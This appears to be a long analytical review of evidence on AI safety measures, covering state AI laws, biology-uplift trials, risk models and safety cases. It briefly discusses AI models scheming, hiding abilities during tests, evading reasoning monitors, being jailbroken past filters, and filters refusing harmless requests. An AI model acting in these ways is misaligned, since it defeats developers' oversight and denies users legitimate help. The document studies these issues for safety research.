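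The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. *Null Compliance* (2024) reported no known complaints, but since complaints could so easily go astray, their absence is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

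The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, such as training staff to handle complaints and asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

The experts who rated outside audits so highly in the 2024 survey had been told to assume a competent regulator. New York is an example of what can happen without one. Its experience is weaker evidence about audits of the most powerful AI models, because far fewer companies make them and a determined regulator could examine every company.

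### What the new state laws will record

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it should be much easier to tell who is covered than under New York City's hiring law.

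Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These laws should produce much better evidence on compliance. Regulators will know who has published a framework and who reports late, and the Illinois audits should provide an outside check that is hard to get from public documents alone.

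The incident counts will be harder to interpret. A rise may only reflect more users or better monitoring, as with the incidents that companies disclose voluntarily, and from 2027 it may also reflect a second state requiring reports. A report written within 72 hours will often contain less information than one written within 15 days, and the same incident may appear in several states' records. Regulators could make the records more useful by asking companies how they discovered each incident, which safeguards were running, and how many tasks their systems carried out that year.

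Companies began to adapt before some of these laws took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This may be an early effect of the laws, but it makes their effect harder to measure by comparing the years before and after they start.

### Comparing places with and without a law

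Governments rarely choose at random where a law will apply. Researchers who want to know whether a law reduced harm often use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in harm in a place that introduced the law, measure the change over the same period in a place that did not, and subtract one from the other:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

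Here $T$ is the rate of harm in the place with the law and $C$ is the rate in the comparison place. In an invented example, one state starts requiring safety tests for chatbots that give medical advice, and a neighbouring state does not. The figures are dangerous answers per million conversations.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 40 | 30 | −10 |
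| State without the law | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| Estimated effect | | | −8 |

The law probably prevented 8 dangerous answers per million, and either of two simpler comparisons would overstate its effect. The number fell by 10 per million in the state with the law, but two of those would probably have disappeared anyway. After the law, that state had 18 fewer per million than the other state, but it already had 10 fewer before the law.

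The estimate of 8 is right only if the rate would have changed by the same amount in both states without the law. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, but it is more believable if the two rates moved together for several years before the law.

A law that improves reporting can make the method give the wrong result. Suppose both states at first learn of only half the dangerous answers, and the new law also makes companies report all of them. Recorded cases per million then rise from 20 to 30 in the state with the law and fall from 25 to 24 in the other. The estimated effect is $10 - (-1) = 11$, so a law that prevented 8 dangerous answers per million appears to have caused 11. This error could easily occur with laws that require incident reports. Researchers would need a measure of harm that does not depend on the law, such as hospital records or covert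 tests in both states.

It is also hard to find a comparison group for laws on leading AI models. A few companies develop these models, and they tend to apply one policy everywhere. If California's law leads a developer to improve its filter, people in Texas get the better filter too. Harm then falls by the same amount in both states, so comparing them shows no effect however well the law works. Using the different starting dates of the state laws doesn't help much either, because the laws cover the same companies.

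Researchers could compare companies instead of states, for example those above and below the RAISE Act's revenue threshold, but the groups would be tiny. Suppose a law applied to only one of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and that company then improved the most. If the law had no effect and each company was equally likely to improve the most, the chance of this result would be one in nine, or 11%, which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. Large companies also differ from small ones in ways that affect how fast they improve, such as the size of their safety teams.

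Difference-in-differences is better suited to laws on how thousands of employers, hospitals or schools use AI. Researchers could compare the hiring of women and ethnic minorities in New York City with hiring in similar cities before and after July 2023. The employer that stopped using its tools for New York jobs, but not for jobs elsewhere, made the kind of change this method can detect. Choosing a starting date would still be difficult, because the city passed the law in 2021 and delayed it twice, and some employers may have changed their practices early. If few employers changed anything, the effect on hiring across the city could also be too small to detect.

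Regulators can make this easier by randomizing some of their enforcement. An agency that can inspect only some employers could choose them by lottery and later compare them with the rest. New York City could have learned this way whether inspections lead more employers to publish their audits and, with enough employers and data on whom they hired, whether inspections reduce discrimination.

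## Where the kinds of evidence disagree and where they are missing

Researchers seldom study the same question with several methods, so it is hard to tell how well a laboratory result or an expert's forecast would hold up in practice. One exception is AI help with biology, which is a danger rather than a safety measure. Researchers have studied it with a benchmark, forecasts and a randomised trial, and the results seem at first to conflict.

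### Two wrong forecasts

For their 2025 study of biological risk, Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, an organisation that develops such tests, then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

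The next forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks in the Active Site trial, which compared people using only the internet with people who also had AI models.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
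| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed with AI models. Four of 77 people did, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. The median forecast of 12% for novices without AI is compatible with the results, since five of 76 people succeeded and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

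The virologists made a different mistake: they mainly underestimated how hard beginners find laboratory work. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, from 30% to 40%, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The trial's designers had also expected too much of beginners, even after consulting experts and running a pilot. The exception was growing cells, which Hong and colleagues report was much easier for novices than expected, although it is supposedly a skill people learn from a mentor.

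The evidence that superforecasters know more about such trials than virologists do is weak. If the superforecasters did not differ from the two groups of experts, a gap at least as large as the observed one in forecasts for people with AI would occur about 24% of the time. For the virologists compared with everyone else, the figure is 6.5%. Parry and colleagues also redrew their sample many times by computer, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws, which supports the ranking but is not conclusive. All 77 people were also forecasting the same trial. The superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and the result was low, but they would have looked worst if AI had helped as much as the virologists expected.

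### Small changes in the estimated danger

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

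This small change may be reasonable, even though the forecasters had badly overestimated the models. The question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and a forecaster who thinks most of the risk comes from laboratory accidents has little reason to revise their estimate because novices did badly with chatbots. An attack also requires a motive, materials and a way of spreading the disease, none of which the trial studied. The forecasters did consider the trial relevant, since their median rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

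The disagreement between the two forecasting studies is more troubling. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI had done so by April 2025, yet when Parry and colleagues ran their survey later that year, the median forecast was still 0.3%.

The two studies surveyed partly different groups of people and defined the disaster slightly differently, and some forecasters may not have heard about o3's score. But people may also exaggerate the importance of an event when they are asked to assume it has happened. If so, the forecast that safeguards and DNA screening would bring the risk back down to 0.4% could also exaggerate the effect of those measures.

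### Why the results are compatible

A virology test measures whether a model can answer technical questions written by experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one new model's score, says the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. That score also leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that include images, although laboratory work often requires judging what cells look like.

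Novices do not make full use of a model's ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave people biology problems to solve at a computer. Access to models made novices about 4.2 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and novices with access outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

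The improvement is smaller still at the laboratory bench. In the Active Site trial, the estimated improvement on a typical task was only 1.4-fold, and its whole plausible range lies just below the range for work at a computer. The two estimates come from different statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is probably real.

Many people took the gap as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. Researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND tested this in November 2026 by reviewing the participants' notebooks and chats. They focused on the DNA task, in which people had to pick the right fragments from a list before joining them together. The original records suggested that 56 of the people with AI had requested the right fragments and that only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded, which made poor practical skill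 look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that only 29 people used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. This probably overstates beginners' manual skill, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, part of the failure happened at a step that needs no laboratory, and the models often gave wrong advice there. A benchmark of that step could have predicted the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

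In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA, and it succeeded more often in a real laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. All three real attempts succeeded. The researchers suspect this was because they showed the model its programming errors until the program ran, whereas in the simulation it did not always check its own work. The comparison is weak, because three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. But it shows that the gap between simulated and real results depends on who or what does the manual work, since the robot did not need tacit knowledge.

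All this makes a low benchmark score more informative than a high one. A model that knows less virology than a virologist is unlikely to turn a novice into one, and developers long relied on low scores to help rule out danger. According to the article on the trial published by METR, they can no longer do this because models now beat experts on most of the biology tests. A high score doesn't show whether anyone can use the knowledge. The trial doesn't show this for today's models either, and it may have understated how much the models of 2025 could help people with more practice using them.

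Better evidence may come soon. *Active Site*, a description of projects for fellows of the research training programme MATS, mentions a new study of novices in 2026. After seeing the first result, the forecasters predicted a success rate with AI of 7% if the study were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They have underestimated the models once and overestimated the models' usefulness once, so these forecasts may be too low or too high.

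### Common causes of disagreement

The same few differences explain many other conflicts between studies of AI safety. One is that the studies measure different quantities. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks fail to predict how well models do with patients because the benchmarks rely on unstated assumptions, such as that patients describe their symptoms clearly. Better questions can remove some of these assumptions, but only data on patients can show whether a benchmark score correlates with their health. Likewise, only data on harm can show whether a model's refusal rate is a good proxy for it.

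Hong and colleagues point out that AI has helped trained researchers work faster but gave novices in the trial little help. A safeguard that makes no measurable difference to novices could therefore still matter for a trained biologist, but nobody has tested this in a large trial.

The date of a study matters more here than in most fields. Only nine months after the trial was published, Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models had overcome some of the obstacles.

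Studies of safeguards can disagree because some attackers are more persistent than others. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that closed models frequently refused such requests, especially those involving viral proteins. The participants in the first study had hours to rephrase a question or try another model, while Lee and Worland's team gave set tasks to automated agents and counted refusals. Both results can be correct, but *LLM Novice Uplift* is the better guide to misuse because it tested persistent humans.

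The people who produce the evidence may also benefit from a particular result. Most published tests of developers' filters come from the developers themselves. The Active Site trial was independent of any single company, but one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. The forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. The trial was also registered in advance and judged blind, which would have made it hard to bias the result. Few tests of safeguards have similar precautions.

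### Which measures have which evidence

The table grades the evidence on eight safety measures. In the columns for laboratory tests, trials and field records, "good" means researchers compared enough cases with and without the measure to detect a sizeable effect. "Some" means weaker or less direct evidence, and "none" means no such study is well known.

The expert column is based on the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues. A measure is rated "good" if more than 60% of experts agreed that it would reduce each of the four risks, "some" if it fell short of that but was among the eight leading measures, and "none" if it was not among the eight. A rating of "none" does not mean that experts thought the measure useless.

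| Measure | Laboratory test | Trial with people | Expert rating | Field record | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Good: attacked with and without them | None: main trial ran without them | Some: 51–84% | Some: covert tests of whole products | None: attacks too rare |
| Filtering of training data | Good: matched models, though small | None: no group used such a model | None: outside leading eight | None: no comparison in use | None: attacks too rare |
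| Alignment training | Some: models may recognise tests | None: users not compared | None: outside leading eight | Some: developers grade real answers | None: users not followed up |
| Labels on AI-made content | None: they work only on readers | Good: several trials | None: outside leading eight | Some: labelled posts can lose readers | None: trials stop at beliefs and intentions |
| Outside audits before release | Some: search for planted flaws | None: no unaudited comparison group | Good: 62–87% | Some: mostly hiring tools | None: no comparison of outcomes |
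| Incident reporting | None: needs real incidents | None: rules cover everyone at once | Good: 70–91% | Some: detection rate unknown | None: better reporting raises counts |
| Risk assessments before release | None: only the tests within them | None: no comparison group | Good: 70–86% | Some: one missed flattery | None: no comparison of outcomes |
| Limits that halt development | None: depends on company decisions | None: too few companies | Some: 51–78% | Some: companies weakened their own | None: effect of a halt unknown |

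None of the eight measures has good evidence of more than one kind. For AI help with biology, researchers could use a trial to check what a benchmark seemed to imply, then use the chat records to find out why the two differed. They can't yet do this for any of the measures.

The measures that experts rate highest are among those whose effects researchers have measured least. Of the three with good expert ratings, only outside audits have had anything like a laboratory test, and that test used an automated investigator and planted flaws. Researchers have tested the filtering of training data by building the same model twice, but filtering is not among the experts' top eight measures.

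The experts may still be right. Researchers can switch technical measures on and off, so these will always have more laboratory evidence than laws. Testing also exposes weaknesses, so untested measures may look better than tested ones. Cases of people defeating filters are well known in the field, while incident-reporting systems hardly exist yet and have had little chance to fail. The experts in the 2024 survey were also told to imagine a competent regulator, which helps audits and reports more than filters, and they answered before Anthropic published its tests of stronger filters in 2025.

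The contrast is also less sharp than it looks from the grades. At the top of their ranges, filters (84%) and outside audits (87%) are almost level. Filters rank lower because some experts doubt that they help against every risk. But a measure can work very well against one danger and be irrelevant to another, so a government worried about biological weapons should give more weight to the ratings and tests for that danger than to an average over all four dangers.

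### Effects on harm itself

Every row of the table has the same grade in the last column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how much measures can reduce risks in the real world among the main gaps in the evidence.

Nobody can observe enough catastrophes to judge safety measures by their results, and people's beliefs about the starting risk differ too much to substitute for that evidence. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a large outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. If everyone agreed that a measure would halve the risk, it would still prevent one such outbreak every 40,000 years at the lower figure and one every 200 years at the higher, a 200-fold difference in its value.

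Harms such as fraud, or self-harm after conversations with a chatbot, are common enough to study, but the data are split between organisations. A developer has records of who used which version of its chatbot, while hospitals, banks and police forces have records of who came to harm. Linking these records would raise serious privacy questions, and a developer has little reason to volunteer for a study that might make it liable. But linking them is technically possible, since medical researchers routinely link such records under strict rules.

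### Models with public weights

Nearly all the evidence on filters, monitoring and banned accounts concerns models that run on their developers' computers. Open-weight models are not far behind in the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two such models, reports that every model in its comparison scored above the average human baseline of 40% on virology troubleshooting questions.

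Open-weight models are easier to study in one way, since anyone can download one, retrain it and publish the result, as researchers did to test the filtering of training data. But there is no record of how people use them. Once people have copied a model, its developer can't see what they ask it, count its failures or tell how many have removed its safety training. Users also create their own versions, so there is no single product to evaluate. No one can add a safeguard to the copies later, so researchers won't be able to compare results from before and after such a change.

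### Measures in combination

Developers use many measures at once, but researchers usually study them one at a time. Saeri and colleagues say that their classification of 831 proposed measures does not cover how the measures affect one another.

How well safety measures work together can depend a great deal on how they interact. If two filters each let through one attack in ten and their errors are independent, one attack in 100 will get past both. If the same attacks defeat both filters, one in ten will still get through, and the second filter adds nothing. Measures can also undermine each other. For example, a company may train a model to behave better and also monitor its written reasoning for signs of trouble. If the training teaches the model to leave those signs out, the monitor will catch less.

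Evidence on combinations of measures is thin partly because there are so many combinations. The 27 measures in the 2024 survey make 351 pairs alone. Trials of pairs are also expensive, because finding out whether two measures strengthen or weaken each other takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size from one measure. Expense is a poor excuse for the lack of laboratory tests, which cost far less. A developer that tests a model with two safeguards could also test it with each one alone and with neither, and publish all four results.

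### Costs and side effects

Developers can count the harmless requests that a filter refuses, and some publish the figure. They know much less about the harm those refusals cause. When Lee and colleagues studied whether AI agents could help people misuse biological software, closed models refused many questions about risky subjects, so the researchers could not measure what the models were able to do on those questions.

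The harm from a refusal is as hard to observe as the benefit. Nobody records the experiment that a scientist gave up, or the patient who turned to a worse source. The drawbacks of company practices and laws include lost staff time and delayed products. Companies know about these, but have commercial reasons to keep them private or exaggerate them. Surveys have not supplied this evidence. At least 91% of the experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, but a feasible measure's drawbacks can still outweigh its benefits.

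### Results that nobody publishes

Publication bias, which kept many antidepressant trials out of print, can make a useless safety measure look effective. Suppose ten teams each test a useless measure and accept the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one team will wrongly find an effect is about 40%. If only the teams that find an effect publish, readers won't learn about the tests that found none.

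AI developers have a reason to withhold bad results beyond the lost sales that a drug company would also face. Reporting that a filter is useless shows attackers a weakness they can exploit. Developers are justified in delaying publication until they have fixed the weakness, but the delay can easily become permanent. A register of planned tests would help because outsiders could see that a test had taken place even while its details stayed secret.

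Some researchers do publish results that are not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues did, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had earlier reported such results from a small pilot. But both studies measured a danger, and it is good news for a developer when its model turns out not to help people misuse biology. A developer has much less reason to publish a trial in which its own safeguard made no difference.

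## Combining the evidence in risk models and safety cases

A company deciding whether to release an AI model may have red-team results, a trial with novices, expert forecasts and its own incident records. It can combine this evidence in two main ways. A quantitative risk model multiplies numbers to estimate how much harm to expect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

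### How a risk model works

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as a product of three things:

$$\text{yearly risk} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds} \times \text{harm per success}$$

They then split the chance of success into steps. If an attacker must complete every step, the model multiplies the probabilities, so three steps at 50% each give 12.5%. If any one of several independent routes will do, the chance of success is

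$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_m)$$

and two routes at 50% each give 75%.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so experts give a range for each. In a method called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the risk, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the ranges were sensible, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

### A model of bioterrorism

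*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, uses six inputs to model the risk that a lone attacker makes a virus and causes an epidemic. It compares the risk without AI help to the risk if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory and helped attackers with planning. Arrows in the table mark the inputs that change.

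| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Low |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Attempts per year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
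| Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

(Righetti's tables label the third input as the share who would be caught, but the calculations use it as the share who succeed.)

Multiplying the first five inputs for each group and adding up the groups gives a yearly risk of 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti's simulation gave 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%). The Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models were less helpful than the AI scenario assumes, since the upper limit for their benefit to novices was 6.9 percentage points, but today's models are more capable.

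Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. These figures are medians of the simulated results, although an expected number is normally a mean. The means are far higher than the medians because a few simulated epidemics have enormous death tolls. If the results roughly follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed quantities, the means are about four times as high. A government weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it saves should use the mean.

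### How much depends on guesses

A filter on dangerous biology questions changes the second input in this model, because it reduces the number of people who can make a virus. If the filter removes half of AI's help in the laboratory for all three groups, the yearly risk falls from 1.14% to 0.67%. If would-be attackers also hear that chatbots have become less useful, and attempt rates return to their old levels, the risk falls to 0.43%.

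No laboratory test can show which figure is nearer the truth. Righetti assumed that AI help would double the rate of attempts in two of the groups, because people are more willing to try something that might work. This assumption is plausible, but it accounts for almost half of the increase in risk from AI.

The original rates are no more certain. For science graduates, Righetti's comparison with past terrorist plots gave about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents gave 0.1. Forecasts in the survey by Williams and colleagues ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti chose 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

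If the true rates were ten times higher or lower for every group, the risk would also be ten times higher or lower. The filter that lowers the risk from 1.14% to 0.67% prevents one epidemic about every 210 years. With the higher rates it would prevent one every 21 years, and with the lower rates one every 2,100 years. In all three cases, it removes 41% of the risk. The model therefore estimates the share of the risk a safeguard removes more reliably than the number of lives it saves.

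Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave their own estimates for Righetti's model. Their medians were similar to Righetti's figures, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. This only mildly supports those figures, because the reviewers had seen them in a draft before giving their own. Some of the reviewers' individual ranges did not overlap.

### From red-teaming hours to fewer attacks

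The filter's 50% effect in this example is invented. To estimate a real one, a developer needs some way to convert a red-team result into a change in the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose doing this through time. Suppose that a novice makes $Q$ requests a day and needs answers to $r$ of them. Without safeguards this takes $r/Q$ days. Red-teaming gives an estimate of the extra time, $E(r)$, needed to get past the safeguards. The chance of success then follows

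$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q)$$

In words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. The safeguard reduces harm because some people give up before then.

Suppose safeguards stretch a three-month project to a year. In the survey Righetti used, the median forecasts were that about 35% of would-be attackers would persist for three months and 5% for a year, so the safeguards would stop 86% of the people who would otherwise have finished. But past terrorist cases suggested that 46% to 58% persist for three months and 5% to 45% for a year. At the upper ends of those ranges, the same delay would stop only 22%. Most of this uncertainty would remain even if the delay were measured perfectly.

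Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that attackers keep making the same requests and only lose time, so it leaves out attackers who switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

### Why test scores are not model inputs

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and describes an "operationalization gap" between what tests measure and what risk models need. Test designers want results that others can reproduce and compare, so they use controlled, simplified conditions. A risk model needs the probability that a particular kind of person succeeds at a particular step, against defenders who react. So a score of 80% on a virology exam does not mean an 80% chance of making a virus, and an attack success rate of 4.4% on a fixed list does not mean that 95.6% of determined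 attackers will fail.

Experts usually fill this gap with their own judgement. Murray and colleagues, who tested their method on cyberattacks, ask experts, for example, how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malware with an AI model if a certain task is the hardest that model can solve. The experts answer such questions for about five levels of ability and for most inputs, which can take up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. Once these judgements are in the risk model, they look like measurements. Jackson and colleagues say that this use of experts partly compensates for poor tests, and they warn against relying on experts too heavily.

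Another problem is that most models treat their inputs as independent. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Many of these pairs probably are related, since an AI that is good at writing malware is also likely to be good at helping it avoid detection. Ignoring these links can badly understate the risk. Righetti's model gives fewer than 10,000 deaths a year if science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and fewer than 33,000 if their rate of attempts rises to one per million. With both changes, it gives more than 100,000. A flawed test can also distort many inputs at once. If an AI hides its abilities during testing, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

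Parts of these models can be tested, although nobody can check the models against a record of AI catastrophes. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and shows only that the expert noticed large errors. Publishing predictions before a trial is a better check. Murray and colleagues' model predicts that each criminal will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of a certain kind once AI masters a particular benchmark, and security companies should be able to see whether this happens.

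A risk model can help with some decisions even if its estimate of total damage is wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the yearly damage but all rank one safeguard above another, a developer has some reason to start with the higher-ranked one. The shared ranking helps much less in deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, because that depends on the total damage. Models also cover only the scenarios their makers thought of, so their totals may be too low.

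### What a safety case contains

Safety cases have become more prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper by safety-assurance researchers. A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. A risk model can supply some of that evidence.

The example by Clymer and colleagues starts from the claim that a chatbot does not raise the risk of a certain kind of misuse above a set threshold. Simplified, the argument beneath it is:

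- The chatbot could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one known route.
- Tests of the safeguards do not understate the risk from that route. The red team is more skilled than the novices, the test questions are representative, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use.
- If the risk starts rising towards the threshold, the developer will notice and correct it within a month.
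- The safeguards will stay in place.

The evidence for the one-month limit includes a simulation in which somebody discovers a universal jailbreak. With the example's inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, which leaves time to respond. A faster kind of attack would invalidate the argument, and the outline makes it easy to see which part would fail. The outline also shows how much still depends on opinion, since six of its claims are supported wholly or partly by expert assessment.

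### How sure can anyone be of the whole case?

A long argument can be weak even if every part of it looks strong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated this for a small piece of a case about cyberattacks. The claim was that within seven days a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline. It depended on seven components: three judgements about evidence and four about the reasoning that connected the parts. If all seven must hold and their errors are independent, 95% confidence in the claim requires a confidence $p$ in each component of

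$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.993$$

A more cautious method adds up the doubts, and gives almost the same answer:

$$1 - 7(1-p) = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.993$$

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the first needs it. The second, adding up the doubts, gives a valid lower limit no matter how the errors are related.

Confidence of 99.3% is very hard to justify for a claim about how quickly staff will notice an unfamiliar attack. A complete case also has many more components than this fragment. With 50 components, each at 99.3%, the first method gives only 69%.

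These totals can also mislead in the other direction. Spelling out an assumption adds a component and lowers the total, so a careful author can end up with a lower total than one who leaves the assumption out. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the weakest part of a case than for comparing two cases. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems. Confidence can also rise if two separate lines of evidence support the same claim, provided they don't share a flaw.

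### Cases that developers write for themselves

A developer usually writes the safety case for its own product, in which it has already invested heavily. Its staff may therefore look for evidence that the system is safe and neglect evidence that it isn't. They may do this in good faith, for instance by choosing a test that happens to be too hard for the model and taking its failure as proof that it lacks a dangerous capability.

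Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will argue for their own systems, and propose having other people challenge the safety case. The team writing the case first looks for flaws itself, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not help to write it then challenge it, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues compare this process to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because there is also a prosecutor. The comparison is good, but a prosecutor can demand documents, so an outside reviewer who sees only what the developer publishes is in a much weaker position.

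*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six reviewers achieved with limited access. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that an AI could cause such harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

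The reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, but they found that the case never defined "severe harm". They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release the model.

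The first part of the argument depended on the assumption that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no case studies or formal analysis to support this, and offered two counter-examples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

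CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold for severe harm that the reviewers adopted. Both events were accidents, but they still count against the assumption, because an AI could make a damaging change that looks like an honest mistake. The review shows that the published argument was not enough to rule out danger from Gemini, but not that Gemini was dangerous.

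The reviewers recommend that developers state which decision a case supports, define the harm, describe the system and who will use it, and share their own analysis of what could go wrong. They also want developers to state how long each case remains valid, because such a case relies on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to add some of them. A large company can easily afford four person-months of work, but the review took three months, and developers often have only weeks before a release. Reviewers would have to start on the argument early and add the final test results later.

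### When safeguards share a weakness

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Anyone building a risk model or a safety case needs to know how often that happens.

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts together miss 1% if their failures are independent, and up to 10% if they are not. Suppose that half of each one's misses come from attempts that defeat both, such as requests in a language that neither handles well. These make up 5% of all attempts. Among the other 95%, each safeguard misses 5 of every 95, independently of the other. The share that gets past both is

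$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^2 \approx 0.053$$

or about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent failures. Even a modest overlap matters.

| Share of each safeguard's misses due to a common weakness | Attempts that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

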